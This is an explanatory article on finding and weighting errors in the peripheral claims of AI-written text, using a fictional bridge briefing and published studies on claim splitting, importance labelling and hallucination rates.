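# Errors in the peripheral claims of AI-written text: how to find, measure and weight them

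## What peripheral claims are and how errors in them survive review

Text written wholly or partly by an AI model usually answers one question and makes many other statements along the way, such as dates, statistics, references and historical details. Errors in these other statements are peripheral errors. They worry editors and evaluators because a checker who is short of time may examine the main point closely and accept the rest with little scrutiny.

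Suppose an AI model drafts the following briefing for a town council. The town, the figures and the reference are all fictional.

> The council should replace the Mill Lane bridge instead of repairing it. A repair would cost £2.1 million and last about 10 years; a new bridge would cost £3.4 million and last about 60. The present bridge opened in 1931, and 18% of the county's road bridges are older. A chase in a 1953 film ends on the bridge. Harmon and Lyle (2009) give a history of steel bridges of this type. Residents who object must write to the council by 14 March.

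A claim is a statement that someone can check on its own. The briefing has about ten, depending on how one divides the sentences. A central claim answers the text's main question or is necessary for its conclusion. Here the central claims are the recommendation and the four figures for cost and lifetime. On those figures, a repair costs £210,000 for each year of use and a new bridge about £57,000. If the repair would actually last 40 years, it would cost only £52,500 a year, and the case for replacement would fail. A peripheral claim gives background, context or illustration, and the conclusion stands without it. For example, the yearly costs would be the same if the bridge had opened in 1913.

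Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) made much the same distinction in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, their paper on scoring the accuracy of AI answers. If a model is asked how many planets the solar system has and then lists them, swapping Earth and Venus in the list is a much smaller error than answering "nine" instead of "eight". Wanner and colleagues had a language model label every claim in such answers as vital, okay or less important. Responses to questions with a single correct answer contained 22.36 claims on average, and the model labelled 4.31 of them vital, about one in five. The share was closer to two in five for open-ended requests, such as a biography, where it is much less clear which facts matter most. Labelling real texts therefore requires more careful tests than these short definitions provide.

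### Importance and salience

A claim's importance is how much the text's conclusion or the reader's next action depends on it. Its salience is how strongly it draws the reader's attention. The bridge briefing contains claims with all four combinations of high or low importance and high or low salience.

| | Draws attention | Easy to pass over |
|---|---|---|
| Much depends on it | The recommendation; the two costs | The deadline of 14 March |
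| Little depends on it | The chase in the 1953 film | The 18% figure; the reference to Harmon and Lyle |

It is easy to run the two properties together. Wanner and colleagues argue that errors in key information do more harm "since this key information receives the most attention". But attention works in both directions. It makes an error more damaging once the text has reached its readers, and it also makes a reviewer likelier to catch the error beforehand. (The reviewer may be a person or another AI model, so long as the check comes before anyone uses the text.)

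Psychologists who study reading measure importance and interest separately, and call material that is interesting but unimportant "seductive details". *Relationship Between Interest And Importance Of Text As Rated By College Readers* describes an exercise in which doctoral students trained in text analysis rated a passage about the physicist Stephen Hawking. They rated the paragraphs on black holes and grand unification high for importance and moderate for interest, and the paragraphs on Hawking's illness and marriage low for importance and moderate to high for interest.

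Reading times also support this. Wade et al. (1993), in *Seduction of the Strategic Reader*, found that skilled readers spent a good deal of time on seductive details even though they considered them unimportant and easy to remember. *Verbal ability and the processing of scientific text* reports that 81 college students, whatever their verbal ability, spent longer on seductive sentences than on the main ones. These people were reading to learn, not to find mistakes, so the results don't measure how often readers catch errors. But they are a reason not to assume that readers pay the most attention to the most important claims, and a colourful peripheral claim may get more scrutiny than it deserves.

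The top right cell of the table is the awkward one. The deadline in the briefing is peripheral by the definition above, because it has no bearing on whether the town should replace its bridge, but it is the most important line on the page for a resident who wants to object.

A real case of a wrong date of this sort reached the US Supreme Court in *Keith Bowles, Petitioner v. Harry Russell, Warden* (2007, opinions on FindLaw). Bowles, who had been convicted of murder in Ohio, wanted to appeal after a federal court denied his challenge to his imprisonment. He missed the first deadline, and a judge reopened the appeal period in an order dated 10 February 2004. The law allowed 14 days, until 24 February, but the judge's order gave the deadline as 27 February. Bowles filed on 26 February. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the appeal was too late and that the courts had no power to excuse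 the delay, even though Bowles had met the deadline in the order.

Neither side's lawyers had objected to the date. Justice Souter, dissenting, wrote that a mistake of a few days was "probably not enough to ring the alarm bell", and that a wrong year would have been a different case. Counting days on a calendar would not have shown whether the date was right, because the 14 days ran from the day the court entered the order in its docket, which could be later than the date on the order. An earlier judgment in the same case had taken 18 days to be entered. To find out the entry date, Bowles's lawyer would have had to telephone the courthouse or go there. The date was the whole practical content of the order, and so central on any definition, but the error still passed because the date looked plausible and was a nuisance to check.

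A human judge made that error, and AI systems make similar ones. AI scribes, for example, are programs that draft a clinician's notes from the conversation with a patient. *One note in three* (2026), a census of three scribes in actual use, counted 37 verified cases of a wrong dose or measured value. A dose takes up only a few characters in a long note, but somebody may act on it.

### Three hypotheses about the periphery

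People who suspect that AI errors hide in the periphery may mean any of three things:

- The error-rate hypothesis: peripheral claims are false more often than central ones. The error rate is the share of claims of a given kind that are false.
- The detection hypothesis: reviewers catch a smaller share of the false claims in the periphery. The detection rate is the share of false claims of a given kind that a reviewer flags.
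- The harm hypothesis: the peripheral errors still in the text after review do real damage.

Any of these could be true while the other two are false. An AI model might get background facts right more often than its main answer, and reviewers might still miss most of its background errors. Or its peripheral claims might contain many errors that nobody notices but that do no harm.

The error rate and the detection rate combine in a simple formula. An escaped error is a false claim still in the text after review, and for claims of one kind the expected number is:

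**escaped errors = number of claims × error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

The last factor is the share of false claims that the reviewer misses. The formula assumes that somebody correctly fixes every error the reviewer flags, which is optimistic.

This example uses a text with 20 central and 80 peripheral claims, close to the one-in-five split that Wanner and colleagues found for single-answer questions. The error and detection rates below are invented.

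| Kind of claim | Claims | Error rate | False claims in the draft | Detection rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 20 | 10% | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Peripheral | 80 | 5% | 4 | 30% | 2.8 |

The results are averages over many such texts, so the number of missed errors can be a fraction, such as 0.4. Reviewers miss seven times as many errors in peripheral claims as in central ones, even though each peripheral claim is half as likely to be false. The text has four times as many peripheral claims, and a reviewer is 3.5 times as likely to miss a false one (70% against 20%). Combining these differences gives 4 × 0.5 × 3.5 = 7.

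More peripheral errors than central ones survive review partly because there are more peripheral claims. If the reviewer caught 80% of errors of both kinds, 0.8 peripheral errors would still escape, twice the central figure. Comparing error rates per claim removes this effect. In the draft, a central claim is more likely to be false than a peripheral one (10% against 5%). After review, the peripheral claim is more likely to be false (3.5% against 2%), so a reader of the finished text has more reason to doubt it.

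Software engineers use a measure much like the detection rate, called defect removal efficiency. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2021) defines it as the percentage of defects that a team finds and removes before delivery, and puts the US average in 2011 at about 85%. A single percentage can mislead when review catches some kinds of defect more often than others. In the example, the review removes about 47% of the six errors in the draft overall, but 80% of those in central claims and 30% of those in peripheral ones.

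A count of errors doesn't settle the harm hypothesis either. With 2.8 peripheral errors escaping review against 0.4 central ones, the peripheral errors do more total harm only if the average central error is less than seven times as harmful as the average peripheral one. Individual errors also vary widely in harm. A wrong opening year for the Mill Lane bridge probably harms nobody, while a wrong deadline could shut out every objector in the town.

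### Why detection can be weak where errors are rare

The error rate depends on what the model has learned, what sources it had, and how carefully it used them. The detection rate depends on how much time the reviewer has, where they look, and how odd the error seems. The two rates therefore don't have to rise or fall together.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, isolated the effect of limited time. In their model a reviewer picks a fixed number of claims at random and passes the text if all of them are true. With two false claims among n, and b checks, the chance of missing both is

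(n − b)(n − b − 1) ÷ n(n − 1).

If a reviewer checks five claims at random in a ten-claim text with two false claims, the chance of missing both is 22%. Adding 70 true claims raises that chance to 88%. The error rate falls from 20% to 2.5%, but the chance of catching any particular error also falls, from 50% to about 6%. A pass, meaning that the five checks find no error, is also weaker evidence that the longer text is free of errors. Someone who began with even odds that the text was free of errors could raise that to 82% after a pass on the ten-claim text, but only to 53% after a pass on the eighty-claim text. Bańka and Chudziak got nearly identical figures when they ran the procedure on claims from two fact-checking datasets.

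Bańka and Chudziak's model assumes a perfect checker who samples claims at random, but real reviewers make mistakes and don't sample at random. Bańka and Chudziak also acknowledge that real claims differ in importance. A sensible reviewer with time for five checks would check the claims the conclusion depends on. This protects the conclusion better than random sampling does, but it reduces the detection rate for peripheral errors to zero.

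Plausible errors are also harder to spot. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined where unsupported numbers came from in papers written by AI research agents. Of 53 such numbers in its samples, 47 were real values from the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The other six were not in the files at all. A misplaced value tends to have a believable size and format, so a reviewer may have to open the underlying file to catch it. Headline results can be wrong in the same way, but a reviewer has more reason to check them against the files than to check a figure in the background section.

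### Why the published text cannot settle the matter

An auditor of a finished text sees only the errors that review missed, and their number depends on both the error rate and the detection rate. Suppose an auditor checks many texts like the one in the example and finds an average of 2.8 peripheral errors in each. An error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 30% would produce that average (80 × 0.05 × 0.7), but so would an error rate of 17.5% and a detection rate of 80% (80 × 0.175 × 0.2). In the first case, the writer is more reliable about background than about the main point, and the review is weak. In the second, the writer is careless about background, and the reviewer checks both kinds of claim equally well. The first case calls for better review and the second for better drafting, but the auditor can't tell from the published texts which is needed.

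This ambiguity affects some striking evidence about AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 100 articles that detection software had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. At least one hallucinated (fabricated or false) claim appeared in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the others. Typical errors were fabricated quotes, wrong statistics and misdated events. Many of these seem peripheral, though a statistic can be the main point of a news story. Because the articles had already been through whatever checks the newspapers made, the 41% doesn't show whether AI drafts started with more errors or editors may have checked them less closely.

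The choice of reviewer alone can greatly change how many errors survive review. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, leaving 29 and 70 errors in the papers. Planting errors measures detection directly, but it doesn't measure how often errors occur in real papers. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how the mix of planted errors compares with the mix in real papers.

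To separate the error rate from the detection rate, an investigator needs either the draft from before review or a detection rate from another source. Dividing the number of flagged errors by the detection rate gives an estimate of the number in the draft. If reviewers catch 30% of peripheral errors and flag 1.2 per text, each draft contained about four. The estimate is less reliable when the detection rate is low. If the true rate were 10%, the same 1.2 flags would imply twelve errors.

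The investigator also has to do this separately for each kind of error, because some kinds are much easier to confirm than others. In *One note in three*, a verification panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected dose and measurement errors and 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Anyone can check a number in the note against the transcript, but confirming an omission requires a judgement about what the note should have contained. A tally of confirmed errors will therefore include more wrong numbers than omissions even if the two are equally common.

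## How to label claims as central or peripheral

To measure separate error rates for central and peripheral claims, an evaluator has to sort the claims first, and the sorting can change the result. In the 100-claim example above, two of the 20 central claims were false (10%), as were four of the 80 peripheral ones (5%). If another labeller classed one of the false central claims as peripheral, the rates would be 5.3% (1 of 19) for central claims and 6.2% (5 of 81) for peripheral ones, so the peripheral claims would look less reliable.

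The basic procedure is to split the text into single claims, add back the context each one needs to be checked on its own, and label each claim before anyone knows whether it is true. It helps to first write down the question the text answers and its conclusion, because every label depends on them.

### Splitting the text

The splitting step in most current methods goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a way of scoring the accuracy of AI-written biographies. It split text into "atomic facts", defined as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse because ChatGPT's held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information.

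Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted a list of atomic facts for each biography, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by the English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. The resulting score, FActScore, measures factual precision, which is the share of facts that the source supports. It counts every fact equally, so the method produces a list of claims but no way to tell which are central and which are peripheral.

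The length of that list depends heavily on the splitting method. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied several methods to the same set of biographies. Depending on the method, the average number of claims that the original text actually made ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography. They consider a split good if it covers everything in the sentence, adds nothing and separates the pieces as far as possible.

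Splitting claims "as far as possible" has no obvious stopping point, however. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York. It splits naturally into one claim for each state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". In the paper's tests, four methods extracted between 7,420 and 27,717 claims from the same collection of AI answers.

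Before splitting a sentence, Claimify keeps only the parts that can be verified, and it sets aside any sentence whose meaning remains ambiguous in context. This makes fact-checking cleaner, but it can remove the most central statement in a text. For example, a filter for verifiable facts may well discard "The council should replace the Mill Lane bridge" because it is a recommendation. This is another reason to write down the conclusion first.

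### Restoring the context

A claim taken out of its paragraph can become impossible to check or, worse, seem true of the wrong person. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the claim "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", from a text about Ann Jansson. Replacing "she" with her name isn't enough if more than one Ann Jansson has a public record, so the claim should refer to "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". If the claim also gives her birth date and club, the checker has to verify those too, and a wrong birth date could make the medal claim fail.

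Gunjal and Durrett therefore ask for claims that stand alone with as little added context as possible. They estimate that added context could cause this kind of misplaced error in about 6% of claims. Labellers may then count a peripheral error as a central one.

Metropolitansky and Larson suggest testing whether a claim has enough context by checking it with and without the missing detail, to see whether the verdict changes. Their example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Without that context, a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI and wrongly mark the claim false. By contrast, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount in Bush's favour needs no added detail, because only one court fits.

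The more recent *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) avoids choosing between short claims and complete ones by using a base fact with separate qualifiers as its unit. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" is a base fact, and "as of 2026" and "excluding overseas departments" are qualifiers that a checker can mark wrong individually. This suits labelling well, because the duty to write to the council and the date of 14 March in the bridge briefing could then have separate labels.

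The order of these steps can vary. A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tells the model to restore a sentence's context and note how its parts relate before splitting it. This order suits argumentative text, where splitting a sentence into a list can easily lose words like "because" that show which claim supports which.

### Labelling by importance to the question

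The quickest way to label claims is to ask an AI model how much each one matters to the reader's question. The main example is a 2025 study by Wanner and colleagues, called the VITAL study here after its metrics. It used 6,733 queries from six existing datasets. Of these, 3,000 had a single correct answer and 3,733 were open-ended.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each query in a paragraph. It then made two altered copies of the answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. GPT-4o also split the answers into claims and labelled them. The labelling prompt contained the query and the full list of claims, and defined the three labels:

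- **Vital:** the claim directly addresses the core of the query.
- **Okay:** the claim gives useful but non-essential support.
- **Less important:** the claim is background or only loosely related.

The model was prompted to ignore whether claims were true and leave checking to a later step. One example in the prompt labels "Washington, D.C. is the capital of Canada" as vital, because it answers the question even though it is wrong. Comparing error rates requires this separation, because a labeller who knows that a claim is false may label it peripheral to excuse the mistake, or central because the mistake is embarrassing. In either case, the label then depends partly on whether the claim is true.

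Human labellers won't know the fact-checkers' verdicts if they label the claims first. An AI model is harder to blind because it may recognise a false claim from its training, whatever the prompt contains. An evaluator can test for this with the altered copies, since a claim and its falsified version should get the same label. In a published example about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", the claims naming the writers were labelled vital in both the correct and the falsified answer, but the claim that the duo wrote the song specifically for Whitney Houston rose from okay to vital in the falsified one. A single case can't show that the falsehood caused the change, but an evaluator could run the same comparison on a few hundred claims.

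The method takes few resources and works for any question, and the next section uses its labels to compare accuracy across the three groups. Its main weakness in the VITAL study is that the same model wrote the answers, split them into claims and labelled each claim's importance. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may reflect the model's biases about importance.

### Four alternatives

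**Counting reference answers.** Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, had three AI models answer the same question independently, then split the answers into claims and merged the duplicates. A claim that appeared in all three answers got a weight of 4, one that appeared in two got 3, and so on. The idea comes from the evaluation of summaries. It is attractive because nobody has to define importance, and it gives finer grades than a two-way label.

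A false claim will usually match none of the reference answers. In an example from Ning and colleagues, one answer wrongly names the Han as China's largest ethnic minority, when the correct answer is the Zhuang. This error is central, but competent reference models would not repeat it, so a literal count of matches would give it the lowest weight. An evaluator should therefore match claims by the point they address (here, which minority is largest) rather than by what they assert about it. Ning and colleagues found that their weighted scores correlated with human ratings at 0.70, on 50 questions with two raters. But this tested the whole scoring system, and the weights could be poor even if the scores were reasonable.

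**Rating relevance and salience.** Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, had a model rate facts from reference documents from 1 to 5 on two scales. Relevance is how directly a fact helps to answer the query. Salience, in their usage, is how central the fact is to the topic, which differs from the attention-based meaning used above. They rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1 and add them:

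**importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4**

With α and β set to 1, a fact rated 5 for relevance and 3 for salience scores 1.5 out of 2. Separate scales are useful because a fact can be basic to a topic without bearing on the question. However, the prompt in the paper's appendix defines salience as importance "for answering the query", which is very close to relevance, so anyone who borrows the method should rewrite that definition. Jafari and colleagues designed the ratings to find facts missing from an answer, so using them on the claims within a text is an adaptation.

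**Grammatical position.** A labeller can call a claim central if it is in a main clause and peripheral if it is in a subordinate one. The labeller doesn't need to know what question the text answers or make judgements about its subject, and a parser could apply the rule consistently. The labeller has to do this before splitting the text into separate claims, because splitting turns every claim into a main clause. But grammar is a poor guide to what a conclusion depends on. Reasons often appear in clauses that begin with "because", and a trivial fact can have its own sentence. Grammatical position may be a better measure of how much attention a claim draws than of how important it is.

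In the **dependency test**, the labeller supposes that one claim is false and the others are true, then checks whether the written conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the claim is central. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), which evaluates video talks made from research papers, similarly scores claims by how necessary they are for answering a given question.

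The labeller has to decide how large an error to imagine in the claim. In the bridge briefing, a new bridge could cost up to £12.6 million before it lost its advantage, so misstating its price as £3.5 million instead of £3.4 million would not change the recommendation. A reasonable rule is to imagine the worst mistake a writer might plausibly make, such as swapping the two lifetimes, which would reverse the recommendation. The labeller should settle this rule before seeing any results.

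The test also mislabels claims when a text gives several reasons that are each enough to support its conclusion. If two independent inspection reports each show that a bridge is unsafe, either could be false without affecting the conclusion, so the test would label both peripheral. Testing such claims together as well as separately fixes this. The test also needs a conclusion, which a biography or an encyclopedia entry may not have.

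### One paragraph under five methods

Suppose the AI model rewrites the Mill Lane briefing more compactly:

> The council should replace the Mill Lane bridge, which opened in 1931, because a repair costing £2.1 million would last only about 10 years, while a new bridge costing £3.4 million would last about 60. A chase in a 1953 film ends on the bridge. Residents who object must write to the council by 14 March.

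The table shows each method's rules applied by hand to five of the claims, for the question "Should the council repair or replace the bridge?" The counts of reference answers are invented and assume that three other models wrote briefings from the same file.

| Claim | Importance to the question | Reference answers | Relevance / salience | Clause | Dependency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repair would last about 10 years | Okay | 2 of 3 | 5 / 3 | Subordinate | Central |
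| A new bridge would cost £3.4 million | Okay | 3 of 3 | 5 / 3 | Subordinate | Central |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | Less important | 3 of 3 | 1 / 4 | Subordinate | Peripheral |
| A film chase ends on the bridge | Less important | 0 of 3 | 1 / 2 | Main | Peripheral |
| Objections are due by 14 March | Less important | 1 of 3 | 2 / 2 | Main | Peripheral |

The grammatical labels are nearly the reverse of the dependency labels. The writer gave the costs as reasons in a "because" clause and gave the film its own sentence, so labelling by grammar makes the claim about the film central and the claims about costs peripheral.

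Reference counts can pick up writing conventions. Writers commonly introduce a bridge by saying when it opened, so all three models might mention the opening year even though nothing depends on it. The year's salience rating is high for the same reason.

The disagreement over the repair's lifetime is more serious. Read strictly, the VITAL definitions reserve "vital" for claims that address the question directly, and only the recommendation does that. The figures count as support, even though the recommendation depends on them, and another labeller might well call them vital. This hardly matters for a trivia question, because the answer is a fact that does not rest on other claims in the paragraph. In an argument, however, labelling claims by how directly they address the question can miss the premises.

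For texts that argue for something, the labeller should use the dependency test to decide which claims are central, with the three-level label as a quick first pass. The labeller can accept the "vital" claims as central, apply the test to the "okay" claims, and check a sample of the less important ones for premises the model missed. For answers to factual questions, the three-level label is usually enough.

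### Where the labels break down

Only the grammar-based method labels the deadline central, and that label isn't useful because the method labels the film central too. An objector would need the deadline and treat the construction costs as background, so whether a claim is central depends on the reader's purpose. An evaluator should therefore list the likely readers and ask, for each, whether an error in the claim would change what they do. The deadline can remain peripheral to the recommendation, with a note that an objector's next step depends on it.

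Claims are also hard to rank when the question is open-ended. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. The share of claims labelled vital in such answers is high, perhaps only because the question gave the model no basis for ranking them. Narrowing the question helps, for example from "Tell me about this person" to "Is this person qualified to inspect bridges?" If the text has no narrower purpose, reporting the errors without dividing them into central and peripheral is more honest.

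Labels also depend on the other claims in the list. In the song example, the claim that the track came out in 1987 was labelled less important in the normal answer, but okay after GPT-4o removed the writers' names. Several other claims about the album and the charts also became okay, and no claim in that version was vital. An evaluator comparing two drafts should therefore label their claims in one combined list, or give the labeller fixed criteria. A text with no central claims is a warning sign. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about films, divides the claims in its model answers into core and context and expects at least two core claims in each. Under its instructions, an outline with fewer is inadequate, and a context claim should not be promoted to fill the gap.

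Finally, splitting a text into claims can add many trivial but true claims to the periphery. The normal answer about the song produced 22 claims, including "Boy Meets Girl is a pop group" and "Whitney Houston is a singer", which few writers would get wrong. If finer splitting added 80 true claims like these to the 80 peripheral claims in the 100-claim example, the peripheral error rate would fall from 5% to 2.5% without any change to the text.

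Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements could score over 80% on factual precision while conveying almost nothing. Their remedy is to keep only informative claims that no other selected claim implies. If a text contains "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", for example, "Michael Collins was a pilot" need not be counted too. Removing duplicates this way is worthwhile before comparing error rates. The filter for informativeness needs more caution because it favours surprising claims, such as one about a film chase on a council's bridge, over important ones.

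### Measuring agreement between labellers

At least two people should label a sample of the claims independently. They need the same list of claims, or differences in how they split the text will look like differences in judgement. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of claims that get the same label. Min and colleagues had two annotators check 10% of their data and found agreement of 96%, 90% and 88% for the three AI systems. Those figures measure agreement on whether Wikipedia supported a fact, not on how important the fact was.

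Percentage agreement flatters labellers when one label is much more common. If 80 of 100 claims are peripheral, somebody who calls everything peripheral will agree with a careful labeller 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two labellers, corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Suppose two labellers each call 20 claims central and 80 peripheral, and they agree on 12 of the central and 72 of the peripheral claims. They agree on 84% overall, but chance alone would produce 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 0.5. The percentage makes their agreement look better than kappa does because it includes agreement expected by chance. A labeller who calls every claim peripheral gets a kappa of zero.

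Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two labellers and with missing labels. It can account for the order of the labels, so that confusing "vital" with "less important" counts as a larger disagreement than confusing "vital" with "okay". Metropolitansky and Larson used it to measure agreement among three annotators who judged whether sentences contained a factual claim. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after the annotators discussed their disagreements. Judging importance is probably harder, so evaluators should plan for practice rounds for that task too.

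Once the fact-checkers have finished, the labellers' agreement on the false claims is worth checking separately. There are usually few false claims, and their labels alone determine how many errors count as central and how many as peripheral. If the labellers disagree about any of them, the evaluator can calculate the error rates under both labels and report the range.

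## Does AI text contain more errors in its peripheral claims?

The little direct evidence available suggests that peripheral claims in AI text are no more likely to be wrong than central ones. In the closest thing to a proper test, sources supported an AI model's less important claims more often than its most important ones, by a small or large margin depending on the kind of question. But peripheral claims include both very easy facts and rare, specific ones, so an average over them can hide a high error rate in the rare ones.

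### What a fair comparison needs

Once the claims are labeled, an evaluator draws a random sample of claims with each label from many texts. The evaluator needs about 435 claims of each kind to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10% at the usual standard of 80% power and a 5% significance level.

The person checking the claims shouldn't see which ones are labelled central or peripheral, because they may search harder when checking central claims and so find more errors in them. Shuffling claims from different texts together helps to hide this. The checker also needs a separate verdict for claims that the sources neither support nor contradict, or gaps in the sources will look like errors in the text.

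The two samples will differ in more than importance. In the bridge briefing, the costs and lifetimes may have come from the council's files, and the opening year and the film chase from the model's memory. The evaluator should therefore also compare dates with dates, names with names, rare facts with equally rare facts, and claims from memory with other claims from memory. Views of a subject's Wikipedia page are a rough guide to rarity.

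Both the raw and the matched comparison are worth reporting. Readers can use the raw one to judge how far to trust a typical background claim, and the matched one to see whether a model is less accurate about a fact because that fact is background.

Errors also cluster within documents. In *One note in three*, the census of AI medical scribes, all 18 findings about illnesses assigned to the wrong relative came from a single consultation. They are much weaker evidence than 18 findings from different consultations would be. A standard correction multiplies the variance of an error rate by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of claims per document and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document. With ten claims per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 435 claims give about as much information as 230 independent ones. The census calculates its margins of error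 by resampling whole consultations, so it doesn't need to estimate ρ.

No published study seems to have met all these conditions.

### The nearest direct test

The VITAL study (Wanner and colleagues) comes closest to answering this question, because it reports support rates for all claims and for vital claims separately. The table below shows the results for GPT-4o's ordinary answers, before the model removed or falsified anything. The last row is calculated from the other four.

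| | Single-answer questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 22.36 | 29.04 |
| Vital claims per answer | 4.31 | 11.34 |
| Share of all claims supported | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| Share of other claims supported | about 85% | about 84% |

For single-answer questions, the calculation subtracts the supported vital claims from all the supported claims and divides by the number of other claims:

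**(22.36 × 0.826 − 4.31 × 0.728) ÷ (22.36 − 4.31) = 15.3 ÷ 18.05 ≈ 85%**

About 27% of vital claims lacked support, compared with 15% of the others. This is the opposite of what the error-rate hypothesis predicts. For open-ended questions, the difference was about 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to rely on.

Most unsupported claims were still outside the vital group, because that group is small. On these averages, an answer to a single-answer question contained about 1.2 unsupported vital claims and 2.7 other unsupported claims.

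The calculation is rough because it uses averages. Suppose one answer has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 30 claims, 18 of them supported. The two percentages average 80%, but only 70% of the 40 claims are supported. If Wanner and colleagues averaged percentages across answers, the true figure for the other claims could differ from 85%. A gap of 12 points would probably remain after correcting for this, but the gap for open-ended questions might not.

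A claim marked "unsupported" may also be true. The checking model compared each claim with documents that came with the question, so a true claim failed if those documents didn't mention it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the FActScore method, on which the VITAL study's checking is based, with human annotators who could search the whole internet. FActScore's verdicts matched theirs on only 70% of 786 facts, mainly because it relied on a single Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty didn't mention it. A film's director is background in an actor's biography, so this kind of mistake probably affects peripheral claims most. If so, GPT-4o's peripheral claims were even more accurate than the table suggests.

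The "other" claims include claims labelled "okay", and the dependency test would class some of these as central. GPT-4o, which is now an old model, also checked its own answers.

Unsupported vital claims also tended to occur together in the same single-answer responses, probably because one wrong answer often makes several vital claims wrong. If each vital claim had an independent 27% chance of lacking support, about 75% of these responses would contain at least one unsupported vital claim, but only 45% did.

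### Easy filler and rare specifics

The choice of questions may explain much of the gap. Many of the single-answer questions came from trivia collections, and trivia writers choose questions that people may get wrong. The answer is therefore the hard part of the paragraph, and the rest contains easy claims like "Whitney Houston is a singer". In a briefing where the model takes the main figures from a supplied file and writes the history from memory, the history could easily be the harder part.

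The average error rate for peripheral claims can also hide large differences among them. In the earlier 100-claim example, 4 of the 80 peripheral claims were false, or 5%. Suppose 60 of the 80 are filler with an error rate of 1%, and 20 are specific details with an error rate of 17%. The expected number of errors is still four (0.6 + 3.4), and the peripheral average is still half the central rate of 10%. But the specific details are more likely to be false than the central claims.

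*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models are especially prone to errors in rare details. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn the patterns that some facts follow, such as how plurals are spelled, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. A model that never learned someone's birthday can still produce a plausible date.

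Their proof links writing true statements to the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones. The model counts as judging a statement true if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that:

**error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (true options ÷ false options) − calibration gap**

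For a birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so the ratio of true to false options is below 1%. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as true and their total probability in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this gap is small after pretraining. If it is negligible, a model that misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays will write false ones at least 19% of the time.

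The proof also covers an earlier result about facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The share of such facts is a standard statistical estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong just after pretraining. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) gives the minimum error rate as the share of facts seen once minus the model's miscalibration, so a badly calibrated model could in principle make fewer of these errors.

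More training text may not remove the problem. The 2023 version of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which introduced the earlier result, points out that in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. *Innovation* (2026) has since added other lower bounds on the rate of such errors.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

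Stronger models still have difficulty with rare facts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% and 70.8% of questions correctly on two tests of short factual questions, according to hugobowne's summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The other 30% may include questions it declined to answer, so these scores don't imply a 30% error rate.

The theory concerns rare facts, which can be central or peripheral. A model that has to answer "When was this person born?" must give a date, but a model writing a background paragraph can leave the date out and mention something it knows better. This might make peripheral claims more accurate on average, as long as the model has enough reliable facts to fill the space. Rarity also doesn't explain every error. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about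 facts that recur in the training text, such as references to well-known publications.

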